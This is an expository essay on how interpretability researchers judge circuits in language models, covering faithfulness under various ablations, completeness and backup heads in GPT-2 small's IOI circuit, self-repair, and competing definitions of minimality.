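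Miller and colleagues report a case where this makes a dramatic difference. They tested a published circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, out of football, baseball and basketball. With the whole network under mean ablation, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Under resampling it was 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the ablated network answered accordingly. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resampling. Mean ablation asks why the answer is football rather than no particular sport, and resampling asks why it is football rather than, say, baseball. A circuit needs to do more to pass the second test, since it has to overcome a signal for the wrong answer. (Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the network recalls such facts, so the 0% does not refute them.)

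Zero ablation removes everything the ablated components provide, including the information that a name is due, so a circuit that works under zero ablation has to explain more. But zero ablation is a poor way to study why a name comes next at all, at least when researchers combine it with the logit difference, because a circuit could get a perfect score while giving its highest logit to "the".

A second difficulty would remain even with a better metric. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that a fact and its contrast should have a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, similarly advises that altered prompts should remove the relevant information and leave the rest as similar as possible. Zero ablation fails this requirement badly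 because it puts the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

A better test would use an ordinary prompt that calls for something other than a name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John took a drink of" keeps the names in the same places and changes only two words of the original, but its natural continuation is something like "water". Resampling from prompts like this and measuring the total probability of all names would test what makes the network produce a name rather than an object. Most of the mechanism for choosing between Mary and John might well be irrelevant to the answer.

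The advice to use mean ablation also needs a qualification, because the mean depends on which prompts are averaged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies networks trained with most of their connections removed, takes its averages from the general text the networks trained on. Few places in general text call for a name, so such an average would not carry the information that a name is due. Mean ablation would then bring the wider question back in, much as zero ablation does, and circuits would have to include more. The paper does report that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching does. A description of mean ablation therefore needs to include the prompts behind the mean in order to identify what is being explained.

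### Too many mechanisms

Treating the explanandum as a contrast raises its own problems. In *Compare and Contrast*, Kohár and Krickel (2020) argue that Craver and Kaplan's account needs to be modified to avoid three, which they call Odd Ontology, Multiplication of Mechanisms and Ontic Completeness. Kohár's earlier talk gives much of the background.

Craver holds that mechanisms are real whether or not anyone discovers them. Kohár thinks this arguably commits Craver to the same view of phenomena. But half of the phenomenon "Mary rather than John" never happened, and it is strange to suppose that a real object has the function of producing it.

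The multiplication problem is easiest to see in Kohár's example of a car travelling at 90 km/h. We can ask why it is going at 90 rather than 88, rather than 80, or rather than standing still. If each contrast has its own mechanism, the car contains three mechanisms, two of which probably consist of exactly the same parts. Since we could name any number of other speeds, the car would contain an unlimited number of mechanisms made of the same parts. Kohár objects that in practice scientists use one model to account for many contrasts.

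If every combination of replacement prompts and metric has its own best circuit, then GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit for three-name prompts, another for prompts that repeat the other name, and so on. But most researchers who talk about "the IOI circuit" mean something that was in the network before they chose a test.

Kohár's repair is to take contrasts out of the mechanism and put them into the explanation. He separates three things:

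- The mechanism is a real process, and there is one for each phenomenon, where we understand the phenomenon broadly.
- A mechanism description is a text about how the mechanism works. Norms of completeness apply to the description. This seems the right place for them, since a real process cannot leave out any of its own parts.
- An explanatory text answers a particular why-question, and only here do contrasts come in.

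A why-question has the form ⟨f, G⟩, where f is what happened and G is a set of alternatives that excludes f. The answer has the form "because C_f rather than C_G", where C_f is a set of components of the actual mechanism and C_G is a set of components it might have had instead. The answer is correct if replacing C_f with C_G would give a mechanism for an alternative in G.

In the car example, f is travelling at 90 km/h and G might be standing still, so C_f could be a running engine and C_G an engine that is switched off. In IOI, f is the preference for Mary and G is the preference for John. C_f could be the S-Inhibition Heads steering attention away from John, and C_G the same heads steering it away from Mary. Resampling makes almost exactly this substitution. It changes what a component does and leaves the component in place, but mechanists count activities as part of a mechanism, so Kohár's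 scheme can probably cover this case.

The repair gives a sensible result for the Tracr network. On the input y, x, z, x, w the final output is 0.4, and on z, w, w, y, x it is 0.2. If we ask why the output is 0.4 rather than 0.2, the answer is that two of the five characters were "x" rather than one. The last character is fifth in both inputs, so the disputed edge is not part of the answer. It is still part of the mechanism, because the head uses the information it carries. Miller and colleagues say we have to decide whether handling position is part of the task. On Kohár's view, we only have to decide whether it is part of the question, and a complete description of the mechanism would include it either way.

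So a circuit found by resampling helps answer one question, and its faithfulness score applies to that answer. Kohár counts it as an advantage that we can construct good answers from incomplete descriptions, which suits the IOI circuit because it omits the MLPs. But this account leaves the boundaries of the mechanism unclear. Kohár says there is one mechanism for each phenomenon "broadly individuated", without saying how broadly. If producing a name at all is part of the same phenomenon as choosing Mary, the IOI mechanism is much larger than the 26 heads. Otherwise, we need a reason for separating the two phenomena that doesn't appeal to contrasts.

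### Whether circuits become arbitrary

A sceptic could accept all this and conclude that circuits reflect researchers' choices more than the workings of networks. Researchers choose the contrast, the contrast determines the circuit, and a researcher with a disappointing score may be tempted to try other replacement prompts until the circuit passes. Miller and colleagues found that the discoverers of the Docstring circuit, who ablated nodes by resampling, would have had less reason to trust it if they had resampled edges, and perhaps more if they had replaced the edges with mean values.

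The usual reply is that choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. Whether changing a particular head would turn "Mary" into "John" is a fact about GPT-2 small, and it doesn't depend on who asks or why. The Tracr network supports this reply. Once Miller and colleagues had matched the answer key to the ablation, three different search methods agreed on the circuit. They agreed because of how the network was built, not because resampling forced them to. I would add that the reply requires researchers to fix the contrast before they see the scores.

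The reply also applies to only some of the choices in an ablation method. The replacement value, the prompts used to compute it and the metric change the question being asked. The choice between edges and nodes and the choice of token positions are instead part of the hypothesis, and Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit in the form in which they state it. The number of prompts in an average doesn't change the question either, since a larger sample gives a better estimate of the same mean. Yet each of these choices moved the IOI score. The range from below 0% to above 100% therefore reflects partly different questions and partly ordinary measurement problems, which the reply does not cover.

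The claim that relevance is objective once we fix the contrast is also incomplete, because it doesn't say what makes something relevant to a contrast. Kohár and Krickel list this among the challenges that remain after their modification, and offer their own answer. The rule in Kohár's talk is too permissive as it stands. If we replace a car's running engine with a dead one and its leather seats with cloth ones, the car stands still, and the rule would accept the seats as part of the explanation.

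Fixing the contrast still leaves more than one answer, even if we allow only replacements where putting back any one of the original components would undo the change. This amended rule excludes the seats, but a dead engine would stop the car, and so would locked brakes, and each passes the rule on its own. Both answers are objective, because both are facts about the car.

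## Completeness: whether the circuit contains everything the model uses

A circuit can give the same answers as its network and still omit half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, which run in parallel and share no components. The network gives the right answer if either of them works (a logical OR). If a researcher finds only C₁, that circuit is perfectly faithful, because it gives the right answer by itself. But the network also uses C₂, and comparing outputs on ordinary prompts will not show that C₂ is missing.

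The omission shows only when a researcher knocks out components. Without C₁, the whole network still gives the right answer through C₂, but the circuit has no components left. Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for this kind of difference.

### The incompleteness score

Let K be any set of components from the circuit C. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K is the circuit without K, M \ K is the whole network without K, and F is the average logit difference, as before. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every K. When K is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful.

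For the imaginary network, let F be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and treat C₁ and C₂ as single units:

| Proposed circuit | K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C₁ alone is incomplete, since one bad K is enough. The two sub-circuits together are complete.

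A circuit can score zero for every K and still be missing components. Suppose two components outside the circuit push the logit difference in opposite directions by the same amount, whatever happens inside the circuit. Leaving out both changes nothing, so the score stays at zero. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, define completeness in a way that covers this case. They count a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under some ablation of the network, and they require a complete circuit to contain every relevant parameter. Both of the opposed components are relevant, because removing either one alone would change the output.

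Nobody can check either version in full for a circuit of realistic size. Even if we count only heads, the IOI circuit has 26 of them, which form 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing each subset requires running both the damaged circuit and the damaged network on enough prompts to get an average. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets K to try.

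### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues first suspected that they had missed something because the heads they found came in groups that did similar jobs. To look for more heads like these, they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search with those heads knocked out, they found that other heads were now doing their job.

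These became the eight Backup Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues kept heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect of more than 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular Name Movers. Two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both names, and two attend mainly to John. After the knockout, the Negative Name Movers also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one began to favour it.

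With the backups included, Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit on three kinds of K. The first kind was random subsets of the circuit, of which they used ten, and the second was whole classes of heads, such as all the S-Inhibition Heads. The incompleteness scores for both kinds were small, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

They then used a greedy search to look for sets K with high incompleteness scores. At each step, the procedure draws ten random heads from the circuit and adds one of them to K. According to the main text, the search maximises the incompleteness score. The printed algorithm instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance, so it may have missed sets with even higher scores. It still found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

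This 87% matches the 87% of the network's performance that the same circuit recovers only by coincidence. A high percentage is good in that faithfulness test, but here it is bad because it means that, after the same few heads were removed from both, the circuit and the network differed by almost as much as the network's original preference for Mary over John.

The damaged circuit and the damaged network differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so some of those heads must matter a great deal once certain circuit heads are removed. Wang and colleagues could not say what those outside heads do. The sets found by the greedy search mix heads from several classes (one contains two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head), and it is hard to see what the heads in a set have in common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

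The simpler comparison circuit, called the naive circuit, has 13 heads and leaves out the backups and the Negative Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap is smaller than the full circuit's (0.1 against 0.46), but it does badly even on random and class-wise knockouts, where the damaged network performs much better than the damaged circuit. The small gap may be partly due to cancellation, because the naive circuit omits both heads that help the right answer and heads that oppose it. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so the full circuit's 13 extra heads made the incompleteness harder to find but did not remove it.

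### Removing the whole circuit at once

Many later researchers try only one K, the entire circuit. The more the network's output changes when the circuit is removed, the better the circuit scores. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test and cites earlier work arguing that a small sample of sets gives unreliable results.

The test takes little compute, but it can miss an omitted component. Suppose a network has three components, a, b and d, and needs d and at least one of a and b to give the right answer. The proposed circuit {a, d} leaves out b.

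| K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the whole circuit gives no discrepancy, because b has no effect without d. The circuit therefore passes this test perfectly, even though it is missing b, which could replace a. Removing only a gives the largest possible discrepancy.

The IOI circuit probably has a similar structure. The Name Movers would correspond to a, the backups to b and the S-Inhibition Heads to d, since Chen and colleagues found that the backups also receive input from several S-Inhibition Heads. Removing the naive circuit also removes the S-Inhibition Heads, so it could destroy the behaviour without revealing the backups.

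In Chang and Bergen's terms, {a, d} is sufficient for the behaviour, because it works alone, and necessary, because the network fails without it, but it is still incomplete. Their own research isolates small subnetworks that predict the next token from the current one only. In one model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters (not counting those that encode tokens) were enough to track such predictions closely. Chang and Bergen call these subnetworks necessary and sufficient, but say they may not be complete, because other parameters could do the same job.

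The quick test may also be too easy to pass. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to particular prompts, reports that the complements (the model with each circuit removed) had low faithfulness scores whichever method had found the circuit, although the circuits themselves differed in quality. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the complements and randomly assembled circuits both scored between about 0.1 and 0.2. The paper presents the low complement scores as support for the circuits' necessity, but also notes that a circuit and its complement can both score low simply because neither is a self-sufficient set of connections. A network may therefore fail without a circuit because a large part of the network is missing.

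A more direct approach is to remove the circuit and search for another one in what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, using the same automated search for the original circuit and its replacement, and the best replacement circuits had faithfulness close to zero. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it needs different prompts, a different objective or a much larger set of connections. The search could also miss a component, as in the three-component network, where no search for a working circuit can find b once a and d are both gone.

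### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain why automated searches tend to leave out backups. They distinguish three ways a component can combine signals from two others, and build each into a tiny transformer with two heads, A₁ and A₂. The outputs are as follows.

| Gate | Both heads active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
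| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most search methods use noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces one signal with its value on an altered prompt. In the table, this is a move from "both" to "only one". It changes the output of the AND gate and the ADDER gate but not that of the OR gate, so the search misses both inputs to the OR gate. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores one signal, which is a move from "neither" to "only one". It finds both inputs to the OR gate but misses those of the AND gate.

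Methods differ in how many inputs to an OR gate they miss. ACDC never restores a connection it has removed, so once it removes one of the two inputs, the other becomes essential and ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which input it keeps. EAP estimates the effect of each connection with all the others in place, so it misses both.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for connections with both noising and denoising, then combining the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and connections that both find belong to ADDER gates. This sorting requires the two searches to return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, the larger circuit will contain ADDER connections that the smaller one lacks, and these will be misclassified as AND or OR.

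Tests of the combined approach used GPT-2 small, three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and grammatical agreement) and three search methods, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the network more than removing circuits of equal size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the analysis.

They also repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. On IOI, there were more disagreements with noising alone than with the combined approach, and the table shows how many more.

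| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EdgePruning uses optimisation to choose which connections to keep, so its choice between interchangeable ones depends on its random starting values. That would explain why it gains the most stability. EAP finds no OR connections under noising, so it does not choose between interchangeable connections.

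Chen and colleagues then compared the gates that ACDC found on IOI with Wang and colleagues' classes of heads. OR gates nearly always joined heads of the same class, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. AND gates usually joined heads of different classes. For instance, an Induction Head needed signals from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. The search used no information about what the heads do, so this pattern makes it plausible that the OR gates are real backups for a single function.

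The evidence for completeness is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured completeness by removing whole circuits, and they prove that a circuit can get the best possible score on that measure with only one connection from each AND gate, so it could be missing something essential. We can't tell from their results whether the combined circuits would match the network when only some of their components are removed, which Wang and colleagues' criterion requires.

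The analysis also assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. In the network (a OR b) AND d, the OR gate feeds into an AND gate. Noising a has no effect because b still activates the OR gate, and denoising a has no effect because d is still missing. Testing the components one at a time, in both directions, would find only d. A method like ACDC could find more, depending on the order in which it tests the connections.

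### Self-repair

In Wang and colleagues' imaginary network, C₂ runs all the time, whereas the Backup Name Movers do much of their work only after the regular Name Movers are removed. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* describes it in whole attention layers, where ablating one causes another to compensate. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness. But it also occurs in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-2 small.

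Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in several families and sizes of model when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually partial, but it varied considerably between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. Some of it came from small sets of neurons, and some from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. When a head's contribution is removed, this step can magnify what is left, so a network can partly compensate without any component that acts as a backup.

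Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show why backups are hard to find in an intact network. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their solution is to measure each head u twice, before and after removing a chosen set S:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

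A dormant backup gets a high score because its effect grows. A head whose effect stays the same scores zero, whether it is irrelevant or important both times.

With the three Name Movers as S, this score ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. For other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than guessing, so the result depended on removing the Name Movers in particular. When Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the normalisation step held fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling was not the main cause of that growth.

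They then asked whether the new heads would make an IOI circuit more complete. Their measure of incompleteness compares how much the circuit and the network lose when S is removed:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M \ S)] − [F(C) − F(C \ S)]|

| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without backups | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads with the highest scores | 0.24 |

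The eight highest-scoring heads reduced D further than the documented backups did, so Wang and colleagues' list probably doesn't cover all of the compensation, as expected from how they chose it.

D is a much narrower test than the original criterion because it uses a single K. It also compares only how much performance the circuit and the network lose, so a circuit could score zero while performing far worse than the network both before and after the knockout. The wrong heads can also produce a better score. Choosing eight heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, without subtracting their earlier effect, lowered D to 0.18. But removing those heads resembled removing the documented backups much less closely and did more damage on unrelated text.

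The method also works less well outside IOI. Across twelve test cases covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to repair in general, even though they find known backups well.

### Whether an idle backup belongs to the mechanism

Suppose a head does nothing on ordinary prompts and takes over when another head fails. Wang and colleagues' score requires a circuit to include it. Whether it is part of the mechanism for the ordinary behaviour is a separate matter, and philosophers have a theory that ought to decide it. Craver's account of constitutive relevance, known as mutual manipulability, gives conditions under which something counts as a component of a mechanism. As *Mechanisms in Science* presents it, a part X is a component in the behaviour of a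 system S if

1. X is spatially within S,
2. some ideal intervention on X's activity changes the behaviour of S, and
3. some ideal intervention on the behaviour of S changes X's activity.

An ideal intervention, roughly, changes a single thing and affects others only through it. An S-Inhibition Head seems to qualify as a component of the mechanism. It is in the network, changing its output changes the model's preference for Mary, and giving the network a prompt with a different answer changes what the head does.

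Redundancy is a problem for the second condition. In the imaginary network, removing either C₁ or C₂ alone changes nothing. If removing a component had to change the output, neither sub-circuit would be part of the mechanism, and the network would give the right answer without any mechanism. The real Name Movers are close to this case, since removing all three has so little effect.

One reply is that Craver offered only a sufficient condition. The encyclopedia entry stresses this and adds that Craver discusses parts that seem relevant but don't satisfy the condition. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't explain why C₁ and C₂ are components.

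A more helpful reply would allow interventions on a system that has already lost other parts, since removing C₁ is decisive once C₂ is gone. Chang and Bergen's definition of relevance works this way, and it also admits dormant backups. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged, which is a reply to the objection that this definition describes the mechanism of a damaged network. Each backup head still computes the same function of its input and behaves differently only because the input has changed, so it already had the capacity to take over. But if mechanisms consist of entities and their activities, as Machamer and colleagues hold, it is doubtful that an unused capacity is enough to make a head part of the mechanism.

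In later work with Glennan and Povich, Craver moved towards a different view. They treat mutual manipulability as a way to gather evidence about components, and define a component as something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. C₁ and C₂ both qualify because each carries a signal from the prompt to the answer, even though the network doesn't need both. A backup does not qualify if it contributes nothing to the output in the intact network.

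Other philosophers define a component as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the phenomenon. This definition allows for more than one sufficient mechanism. C₁ and C₂ are both sufficient mechanisms, and each has parts it needs. The same is true of a mechanism that uses the Name Movers and one that uses the backups. On this account, an idle backup is part of a mechanism for the behaviour, though perhaps not the one that was operating. According to the encyclopedia entry, the account has yet to be shown to work for particular instances of a mechanism, as opposed to types. Backups show why that is difficult, because a list of sufficient mechanisms doesn't tell us which of them produced a given output.

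These accounts disagree partly because we may want to explain either how GPT-2 small produced its preference for Mary on this prompt or why it would still prefer Mary if some of its heads failed. An idle backup is irrelevant to the first explanation but essential to the second. Wang and colleagues' definitions cover both without separating them. They describe a complete circuit as one that "contains all the nodes used to perform the task", which concerns how the model produced its output, but their formula compares behaviour under knockouts, which concerns robustness. The difference doesn't matter for C₁ and C₂, because the network uses both sub-circuits all the time. But a circuit that leaves out an idle backup can get a bad score even though it contains everything the network used.

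An experiment by Gong and colleagues helps separate the Name Movers' ordinary contribution from the repair that follows their removal. On their prompts, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They then repeated the removal while holding the documented backups at their normal outputs, to stop them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. When they instead held their own eight highest-scoring heads fixed, the total loss was about 1.18. These larger figures are better estimates of what the Name Movers contribute on an ordinary run because they exclude some of the repair. The gap between them and 0.28 is part of explaining the model's robustness.

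The documented backups were already somewhat active in the intact network. Gong and colleagues measured their contribution to the logit difference as 0.57 before the Name Movers were removed (the match with the loss above seems to be accidental) and 1.68 afterwards. The backups therefore explain a little of the model's ordinary output and much more of its robustness. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies a lot between prompts, so a head that looks idle on average may be active on some of them. Leaving a backup out of the mechanism therefore calls for a prompt-by-prompt check.

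Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe how responsibility shifts when a circuit is disrupted. That seems too strong if we only want to explain what the network does when nothing is disrupted. Circuit completeness then demands more than explanatory completeness, which requires only what is relevant to the behavior being explained. But their conclusion is right for anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict the effect of changing the network. For example, if someone deleted the three Name Movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, it would still complete them.

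## Minimality: whether every part is needed, and whether the smallest circuit is unique

The whole network passes the tests of faithfulness and completeness when it is proposed as the circuit, because it matches itself exactly, even after any knockout. Minimality excludes this useless answer by requiring every part of the circuit to make a difference. It is hard to define "make a difference" without also excluding the backup components that completeness requires.

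### Removing one part or several

Wang and colleagues call a circuit C minimal if, for every part v, there is some set K of other parts of the circuit that gives a high value for

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

F is the average logit difference, as before. The researcher knocks out K, then measures how much also knocking out v changes the circuit's performance. If K is empty, the score is the effect of removing v from the intact circuit. This formula comes from the caption to the paper's results. The body of the paper has |F(C \ {v}) − F(C \ K)|, which must be a misprint, because it gives zero on the paper's own example.

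The example is the network with two parallel branches, either of which is enough for the right answer. Say that the first branch consists of a followed by b, the second of c followed by d, and that a branch fails if it loses either part. The proposed circuit contains all four. These are the scores for a:

| K (removed first) | F(C \ K) | F after removing a as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
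| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a alone doesn't change the answer, because the other branch still produces it. Once c is removed, the answer depends on a. The same reasoning applies to b, c and d, so the circuit is minimal. To show that a is needed, K must disable the other branch and leave a's own branch working.

A simpler version of minimality is the leave-one-out test, in which removing any single component must make the circuit match the network less well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) states minimality in this form, drawing on work by Shi and colleagues on hypothesis tests for circuits.

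The leave-one-out test gives the wrong result on the two-branch network. All four parts of the complete circuit fail it, while the incomplete circuit {a, b} passes because removing either part breaks it. Since the four-part circuit is the only complete one, no circuit for this network can be complete and also pass the test. Researchers who apply both tests will probably resolve the conflict by dropping the backups, which will make the network look simpler than it is.

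Wang and colleagues avoid this problem, but their test is easy to pass. Each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has 2²⁵ possible sets K, about 34 million. A head passes if removing it has a visible effect after just one of these sets is knocked out, so a head that does almost nothing might well pass.

### The 1% threshold

For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's class as K. They chose K more carefully where that gave a poor score. Every head then scored at least 1% of the network's logit difference of 3.56. The table shows some of these scores (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero).

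| Head | Class | Removed first | Change when the head goes too | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | The other two Duplicate Token Heads | −1.30 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | The other Negative Name Mover | +0.94 | 26% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | The other two Name Movers | +0.20 | 6% |
| 10.1 | Backup Name Mover | The Name Movers and three backups | −0.12 | 3% |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | All other name-moving heads, including the negative ones | −0.04 | 1% |

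The score ignores the sign of the change, so a head can pass because the circuit does better without it. This is expected for head 10.7, which pushes against the right answer, but odd for head 9.6, a regular Name Mover that is supposed to help. Perhaps the backup heads overcompensate when the last Name Mover is removed.

Five of the eight backups score below 5%, and every other head scores above that. There is a case for keeping even the weakest, 9.0. Only 0.45 of the logit difference was left when it was tested, so its effect of 0.04 was about 9% of the remainder. It is also one of the four backups that closely resemble the regular Name Movers.

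Still, 1% is a lenient threshold for a test that lets the researcher choose K. A useful comparison would add heads from outside the circuit and look for a favourable K for each. If most of these heads could also reach 1%, passing the test would be weak evidence that a head is needed. The measurements also varied between experiments by far more than 0.04. The intact circuit scores 2.62 in the minimality tests, whereas the published faithfulness gap implies 3.10. A difference within one experiment may be more reliable than a comparison across two, but the table of results gives no margins of error.

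Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not interpret any irrelevant heads, though they admit that some contribute little individually. They also say that the exact choice of backup heads makes no significant difference to the circuit's behavior, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the explanation needs these particular eight.

### Four grades of minimality

Another approach is to set a threshold for faithfulness and ask how far a circuit can shrink while still meeting it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality on this basis, taking the weakest from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024). All four require the circuit itself to be faithful.

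- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single part makes it unfaithful.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any set of parts, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer parts.

Local minimality is the leave-one-out test with a pass mark. The following invented network separates all four grades (Hadad and colleagues use a similar one built from logic gates). It has two input numbers, x and y, and six components that each add something to the output:

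| Component | p | q | r | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | x | y | −y | x − y | y − x | 0 |

The six contributions sum to x. Suppose ablation replaces a contribution with zero, and a circuit is faithful only if it outputs x for all values of x and y.

| Circuit | Highest grade | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Removing u changes nothing |
| {p, q, r} | Locally minimal | Removing q and r together leaves p, which is faithful |
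| {q, s} | Subset-minimal | {p} is smaller |
| {p} | Cardinally minimal | |

By the leave-one-out test, q and r are both necessary in {p, q, r}, although each only cancels the other. So the test can wrongly reject backups that the network uses and wrongly accept pairs of parts that a circuit could do without. Wang and colleagues' criterion fixes only the first error, since q and r both pass it with K empty.

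None of the four grades works for the two-branch network if the aim is a complete circuit. The circuit with all four parts isn't even quasi-minimal, because it still produces the behaviour when any one part is removed. Each branch alone is cardinally minimal, so the network has two smallest circuits that share no parts. The grades measure how few parts are enough to produce the behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues ask whether each part ever matters to it.

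### What the search algorithms guarantee

Many discovery methods start from the whole network, consider each part in turn, and delete it if the remaining circuit is still faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that one such pass produces a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, and that repeating the passes until one removes nothing yields a locally minimal circuit. For a network of n parts, one pass takes about n faithfulness checks and the repeated version takes up to about n²/2. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the parts, one pass takes 144 checks and the repeated version takes at most 10,440.

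Pruning can stop much too early. In the six-component network, it deletes only u, whatever order it follows, because removing any one of the other five components spoils the output. It returns a five-component circuit even though p alone would have been enough.

Adding parts to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as when {p} is faithful but {p, q} is not. Hadad and colleagues call a standard of faithfulness monotonic if a faithful circuit always stays faithful as parts are added. Under a monotonic standard, a single pruning pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary faithfulness scores are not guaranteed to be monotonic. For example, adding the Negative Name Movers to an IOI circuit can move its score away from the network's.

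Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. It must also stay close when the parts outside the circuit take any values the network could give them over a region at least as large. Roughly, a circuit that passes this test still passes when a part is added, because the test already allowed for whatever value that part would take. The proof also requires that values different parts take on different inputs can always occur together on a single input, which won't be true of every network.

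Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. In the two-branch network, {a, c} is a blocking set, because a circuit with neither a nor c has no working branch. The others of that size are {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. They prove that, under a monotonic standard, the smallest collection of parts that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Here there are two such collections, {a, b} and {c, d}, which are the two branches. Even with only some of the blocking sets, the method gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. If pruning has already found a faithful circuit of that size, no smaller one exists.

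So far these guarantees apply to small vision networks. Hadad and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits, photographs and traffic signs, and one trained on images from a taxiing aircraft. The circuits were made up of neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. They first pruned in the usual way, checking faithfulness on sampled inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits stayed faithful throughout the region around those inputs. Pruning with a formal proof at each step raised this to 100% and produced only slightly larger circuits, but on the photographs it took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second. The method depends on software that proves facts about a network's behaviour over a whole region. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such software still works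 poorly on transformers, so the method can't currently be used to certify the IOI circuit.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, about 2 × 10⁴³, which is far too many to check. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a clever method could avoid checking every set, and for multilayer perceptrons most of their answers are discouraging.

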